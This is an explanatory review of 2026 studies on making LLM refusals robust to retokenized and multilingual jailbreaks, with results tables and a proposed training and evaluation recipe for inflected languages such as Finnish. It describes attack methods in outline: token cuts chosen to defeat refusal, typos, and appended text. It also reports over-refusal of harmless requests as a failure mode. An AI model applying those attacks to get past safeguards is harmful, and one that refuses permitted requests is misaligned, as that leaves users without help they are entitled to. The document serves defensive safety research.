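Splitting a harmful prompt into tokens in an unfamiliar way can make a model less likely to refuse it, even though the text is identical. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, used consistency training to counter this weakness. They changed only how the prompt was split and kept the response in its canonical tokens.

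They prove that this leaves the best possible model unchanged. Let $Z$ be the text of the prompt, $t$ one way of cutting it, and $X$ the response. Let $\mu$ give the true probabilities of the responses and $P_\theta$ the model's. In ordinary training on example responses, the expected loss is

$$H(X \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(\mu(\cdot \mid Z)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid t)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(\text{canonical tokens} \mid X, t)\big]$$

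The first term is the entropy of the response, meaning how unpredictable it is to someone who knows the prompt, and no training can remove it. The second term is zero if the model predicts the true probabilities for every cut, and the third is zero if it always writes canonical tokens. The lowest possible loss is therefore $H(X \mid Z)$, the same as in training without retokenization. This holds because the program chooses the cut without using the response, so the cut contains no information about the response beyond what is in the text.

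Retokenizing the response, unlike retokenizing the prompt, makes the model predict arbitrary cuts. If a word in the response has two equally likely cuts, the lowest possible loss rises by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, though the text is no harder to predict. Models that Wolf and colleagues trained this way also began to write non-canonical tokens, which made up between 42% and 92% of their output tokens at the three highest retokenization rates, compared with less than 0.1% after prompt-only training.

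### Gains and costs in three model families

For the main experiment, Wolf and colleagues drew 1,547 harmful and 4,053 harmless training prompts, with repeats. For each prompt, they sampled eight alternative ways of splitting it into tokens, which produced on average 3.6 times as many tokens as the canonical split. They trained the model on the canonical split and the two alternatives that changed its response most. Using only these two instead of all eight saved computation and had no detectable effect on safety.

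They then tested each model on 200 new harmful prompts, with cuts chosen to weaken that model's refusal. The table gives unsafe-answer rates in percent and the change in three test scores in percentage points.

| Model | Before | After | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 40.0 | 2.0 | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.0 | 0.5 | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
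| Gemma 3 4B | 38.5 | 9.5 | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |

The unsafe-answer rates may all be too high. In a hand check of 56 answers that the judge model had flagged in an earlier version of the test, only 39 gave harmful help. The drop is still much too large to be a scoring error.

The accuracy losses show the limits of the proof, which covers the best possible model, not the effect of training a real one on a few thousand prompts. The two smaller models lost more than 20 points on instruction following, which would make them unsuitable for most uses.

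Another version of the loss compares the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt instead of its responses. It lowered the rates to between 1.5% and 4.0%, but Gemma's mathematics score fell by 54 points and Llama's general knowledge score fell by 29. Also comparing activations across the response limited the drops to about 1 point in general knowledge and 8 in mathematics, though instruction-following scores still fell by 10 to 14 points.

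Wolf and colleagues also tried the simplest option, ordinary fine-tuning on retokenized prompts paired with refusals and standard helpful answers. On OLMo it reached the same 2.0% unsafe-answer rate, but it lowered the model's scores by 12.8 points in mathematics and 18.5 in following instructions. The difference probably arises because consistency training uses the model's own responses as targets and so changes its behaviour less.

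### Why the training needs both kinds of prompt

Consistency training on harmless prompts alone lowered OLMo's unsafe-answer rate from 40.0% to 31.5%, about the same as training without unusual tokenizations (32.5%). Yet the consistency training removed roughly three-quarters of the difference between the model's final-layer activations for retokenized and canonical harmful prompts. So a model can process two versions of a prompt in much the same way and still refuse only one. This suggests that training on additional ordinary Finnish or Turkish text may fix comprehension of inflected forms without fixing refusal.

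In a shorter run, training on harmful prompts alone caused the opposite failure, with the model refusing 46.5% of harmless instructions, up from 3.0%. After training on both harmful and harmless prompts, OLMo refused 6.8% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, almost unchanged from 6.5% before training, but Llama's refusal rate rose from 6% to 19% on a sample of the same requests. Including both kinds of prompt seems to matter more than their exact proportions. Wolf and colleagues tested mixes with 10%, 29% and 50% harmful prompts, using the activation loss, and found no clear difference in protection against unusual cuts.

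More cuts of each prompt did not make up for fewer prompts. On Llama, using all 320 distinct harmful prompts gave an unsafe-answer rate of 2.2%, averaged over several sampled answers. With an eighth of the prompts, the rate was 6.0%, and with eight times as many cuts of each remaining prompt, it rose to 20.6%. Mathematics performance fell by 7.5, 15.9 and 25.9 points in these three settings. The version that compares activations along the response was not affected in this way. If the response-based loss behaves the same way with inflection, a developer using it should collect more requests before adding more case forms of each one.

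The size of the change also mattered. Cuts that increased the token count by only 28% left the rate at 16.5%, so training on common, easily understood forms may not make refusals hold for rare ones.

The training also protected OLMo against random spelling errors, even though the training data contained none. These errors raised the original model's unsafe-answer rate from 0% to 19.5%, but the trained model stayed at 0%. However, the same training made OLMo and Gemma less safe against an attack that adds text to the prompt. Gemma's unsafe-answer rate under this attack rose from 46.5% to 73.5%. Developers therefore have to retest other known weaknesses after training a model to refuse consistently across forms.

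### The missing signal inside the model

To see what had changed, Wolf and colleagues trained a linear probe on the original OLMo to separate harmful from harmless prompts, using canonical tokens. The probe identified all 63 harmful test prompts with canonical tokens, 60.3% with random cuts, and 31.7% with cuts that were chosen to weaken refusal but gave the same number of tokens. A second probe, for the prompt's topic, fell from 76.2% with canonical tokens to 57.1% with random cuts and 58.7% with the chosen cuts. The chosen cuts therefore weakened the signal for refusal in particular, while the model kept some information about the topic.

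They then used the original probe, without refitting it, on the trained models:

| Training of OLMo 2 7B | Unsafe answers | Harmful prompts the probe identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 31.7% |
| Consistency, harmless prompts only | 31.5% | 33.3% |
| Consistency, both kinds, comparing responses | 2.0% | 92.1% |
| Consistency, both kinds, comparing activations | 3.8% | 98.4% |

The old probe still worked, so the training had restored the signal in its original direction. A steering experiment supports this and shows that the part of the model that produces refusals was intact but had not received the signal. Adding the refusal direction to the model without this training made it refuse 78.7% of the retokenized prompts it had been answering, while adding a random direction of the same size left 92.5% of its answers unsafe. In an earlier version of the experiment, the same steering also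 made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts, so steering can help diagnose the problem but isn't a suitable fix.

All the probe results come from one English-language experiment on one model. A rare Finnish ending might weaken the signal in the same way, and comparing harm scores between two forms would show whether it does.

### Why a new ending is not a new cut

Retokenizing a prompt leaves its text unchanged, so the same response is always right, but changing a word's ending can change the request. For example, a question about learning Finnish *lukemalla* ("by reading") can become one about learning it *lukematta* ("without reading"). A model that recommended novels in both cases could get a perfect consistency score, even though the second user doesn't want to read.

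The second term of the loss is zero when $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x') = \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$. That is the right goal only if the ideal responses to $x$ and $x'$ are the same. This is true by construction for retokenization, but someone has to check it for inflection. The risk is serious in languages that mark negation with an ending, such as Turkish, where *boya* means "paint!" and *boyama* can mean "don't paint!". Training a model to ignore such endings could make it treat a request to prevent harm like a request to cause it.

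Even when two forms make the same request, the ideal responses may differ in wording. For example, an answer about *taloon* may repeat that form where an answer about *talo* would not. A loss that compares every token penalises this harmless difference. A developer could instead give more weight to the tokens that determine whether the model refuses.

The data also costs more because native speakers have to check every inflected version, whereas a program can produce unlimited cuts of a sentence for free.

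### Learning from the model's English responses

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model's own behaviour as the target, but across languages. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives a harmful request in, for example, Bengali, along with its English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The copy in training, the student, receives only the Bengali request and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. The loss gives more weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student's probabilities differ, which tend to be the tokens that determine whether the model refuses.

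The training used English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali requests. The table gives results for the variant that trains on responses sampled from the student. The first three columns of figures are failure rates on MultiJail, counting both unsafe and invalid answers as failures. The average covers ten languages. Korean and Swahili were not in the training data.

| Model | Average | Korean | Swahili | Multilingual exam score |
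|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.2% → 2.0% | 17.5% → 1.3% | 69.5% → 4.1% | 48.2% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.7% → 10.0% | 13.3% → 2.2% | 94.9% → 67.6% | 64.7% → 66.8% |

Rich morphology did not prevent refusal from transferring to Korean and Swahili, which both build long words from many parts. Qwen did poorly in Swahili mostly because its Swahili is weak. The variant trained on the teacher's responses had a failure rate of 63.8%, made up of 57.1 percentage points of invalid answers and 6.7 of unsafe ones.

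Giving the teacher ready-made refusals worked much worse. Llama's exam score fell from 48.2% to 18.6%, and its failure rate was still 11.6%. Qin and colleagues suspect the student learned a shortcut instead of the reasoning behind the refusal. The successful version needs no written responses, but it needs accurate translations of the requests and a model that already refuses reliably in English. Exam scores can't show whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests.

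This method might suit word forms better than plain consistency training. The teacher could see the changed Finnish sentence alongside its translation. If an ending changed "by reading" to "without reading", the translation would change too, and the teacher would respond to the right request. The developer would still have to check the translations, since a translation system that missed the ending would give the teacher the wrong meaning.

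### Updating only part of the model

Changing fewer parameters may do less damage to a model's other abilities. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that contribute to refusing harmful requests but not to answering harmless ones. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if they tend to be active together or if changing one affects the other, and called the resulting chains safety pathways. Some English pathways also appear in other languages, and blocking these shared pathways made models much less safe.

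The training uses harmful requests and refusals in English and in translation, but updates only the parameters on the English pathways, which are 0.5% to 0.7% of the model. The table gives average unsafe-answer rates on MultiJail in twelve languages. LoRA is a common method that trains a small number of added parameters, here about 1% of the model's size.

| Parameters trained | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
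|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 31.9% | 28.1% |
| Safety pathways | 2.5% | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| Random pathways, same number | 9.6% | 9.0% | 26.9% |
| LoRA | 2.5% | 5.9% | 24.9% |
| All | 8.7% | 8.9% | 24.5% |

The pathways did best or tied for best in each model, but their advantage varied a lot. On Llama, a random selection achieved most of the same reduction, and on Gemma, LoRA did equally well. The pathways clearly beat every alternative only on Qwen3, and Qwen3's starting rate is uncertain because another table in the paper, which covers ten of the languages, gives 15.2%.

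To test transfer between languages, Miao and colleagues left one language at a time out of Gemma's training data. The unsafe-answer rate in the omitted language still fell, from 9.2% to 4.4% for Hungarian and from 10.2% to 1.9% for Korean. Training on English alone left a higher average rate than training with translations, at 3.9% against 2.3% for Gemma and 23.4% against 8.3% for Qwen3.

General ability barely changed, with Llama's multilingual exam score going from 51.9% to 51.4%. This makes the method attractive where consistency training would reduce accuracy too much. Refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous fell slightly in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. The method also requires full access to the model's internals, and a developer would first have to check whether the model processes rare word forms through the same pathways as common ones.

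### Training a separate filter

A service that relies on a closed model can put a guard classifier in front of it. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to recognise jailbreak prompts. They started with 540 English prompts and had a language model translate them into ten languages, including the agglutinative Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam. They kept a translation only if it matched the original when translated back and still had the same effect on a model. This left 2,232 harmless prompts and 1,239 jailbreaks across eleven languages.

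The training combines ordinary classification with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the internal representations of prompts with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.55$, the classifier reached an F1 score of 98.5%, and 97.1% on languages missing from its training data. The main test set has only 30 jailbreaks and 30 harmless prompts per language. Even if the classifier caught all 30 jailbreaks in a language, its true miss rate there could be as high as about 10% (at 95% confidence). The prompts in different languages are also translations of the same 60 originals.

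For word forms, the contrastive loss has an advantage over consistency training because it uses each prompt's label. If a changed ending makes a request harmless, that version gets a different label. A developer could put versions of a harmful request with endings like those of *taloon* and *talon* in one group and their harmless counterparts in another. But Jiang and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which often surround the request with long, distinctive text. A plain request with an unusual ending may be harder to recognise.

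### Safety training can cost some languages more

A model can become less useful without refusing more often, for example by giving vaguer answers to harmless questions. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this by comparing released models with versions whose refusal direction had been deleted. Both answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, and a judge model picked the more helpful answer. The safety cost in a language is how often the version without refusal wins:

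$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{version without refusal preferred} \mid L)$$

In a test of three models with 450 comparisons per language, the trained versions' win rate against the released models was 31.6% in English, 35.8% in Chinese, 41.2% in Thai and 44.3% in Korean. All are below 50%, so the judge preferred the released models overall, but their advantage was smaller outside English. Korean is rich in endings and Thai has practically none, so morphology is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Refusals also explain only part of the pattern. When both versions answered, the judge mostly based its preference on how usable and complete the information was.

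Yoon and colleagues found a "double penalty" in many of the languages, with less protection from harmful answers than in English and a higher cost. Qwen3 32B was an exception, with a cost of 57.4% in English and an average of 47.9% in four other languages. They attribute this to safety training that has little effect outside English. To test this explanation, they trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model, one with 20,000 examples of English safety data and the other with 20,000 ordinary multilingual instructions in their place. With the safety data, the cost was again highest in English, at 57.9% compared with 41.6% in the other languages.

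If safety training barely reduces a model's helpfulness on harmless Finnish requests, the training may work well in Finnish or hardly work at all. Adding Finnish safety examples might then make the model better at refusing harmful requests but less helpful with harmless ones. A developer has to measure both effects together, and should compare the quality of answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones as well as counting refusals.

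### A proposed training recipe

The following recipe combines these findings. It is untested for inflection.

1. Collect several hundred varied harmful requests that the model reliably refuses in their base form. Choose more requests over more forms of each.
2. Write each request in several forms, including rare ones, and have native speakers confirm that all versions ask for the same help. Keep versions whose meaning has changed in a separate set.
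3. Add harmless twins in the same forms, with the model's own helpful answers as targets.
4. Train with the consistency loss on the confirmed sets. Use ordinary labelled examples for versions whose meaning has changed, so that the model still has to pay attention to endings.
5. Train a second model on the same number of examples in base forms only. If it improves just as much on rare forms, the extra safety training helped and the inflected examples did not.

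The test set has to separate learning a rule from memorising words. Suppose the training set includes *talo* (house) and *auto* (car) in the genitive and the inessive, but never *kirja* (book) or the illative:

| | Genitive and inessive | Illative |
|---|---|---|
| *talo*, *auto* | *talon*, *autossa* (training) | *taloon*, *autoon* (tests a new ending) |
| *kirja* | *kirjan*, *kirjassa* (tests a new word) | *kirjaan* (tests both) |

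Good results on *kirjassa* but not on *taloon* would mean the model had learned to handle only particular endings. The developer should also hold out a whole language, ideally one unrelated to those in the training data. All versions of a request have to go in either the training set or the test set, or the model may recognise the request from its other words.

### Deciding whether the model is good enough

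The developer should set the acceptance limits before training. The limits below are suggestions, and the results for two trained models are invented. All gaps are measured on words and endings held out of training.

| Measure | Suggested limit | Before | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base requests refused | no lower than before | 95% | 99% | 96% |
| Form gap, upper end of the 95% interval | 3 points | 11 points | 1 point | 2.5 points |
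| All forms refused, shortfall against repeating the base form | 3 points | 9 points | 0 points | 2 points |
| Harmless twins refused, worst form | 2 points above the start | 3% | 21% | 4% |
| Pairs with different meanings answered correctly | 2 points below the start | 96% | 71% | 95% |
| General exam score in the language | 1 point below the start | 62.0% | 61.5% | 61.6% |

Model A has the smallest form gap, but this is because it refuses too much and ignores endings that matter. Model B passes every test. The limit on base requests is necessary because a model that refuses only half the requests in every form also has a gap of zero.

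Showing that a gap is small takes more data than showing that a large one exists. If a share $d$ of $n$ requests get different results in the two forms and the measured gap is zero, the 95% interval extends about $1.96\sqrt{d/n}$ on either side of zero. With $d = 0.11$, as in the earlier example of 22 requests out of 200, the developer needs about 470 requests to bring that distance below 3 percentage points.

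The limits should apply to each language separately. An average over ten languages could hide a 10-point loss in Finnish behind small gains in the others. The exam should also include open-ended instructions, because Llama 3.2 lost only 2.4 points in general knowledge after consistency training but 21.6 in following instructions.
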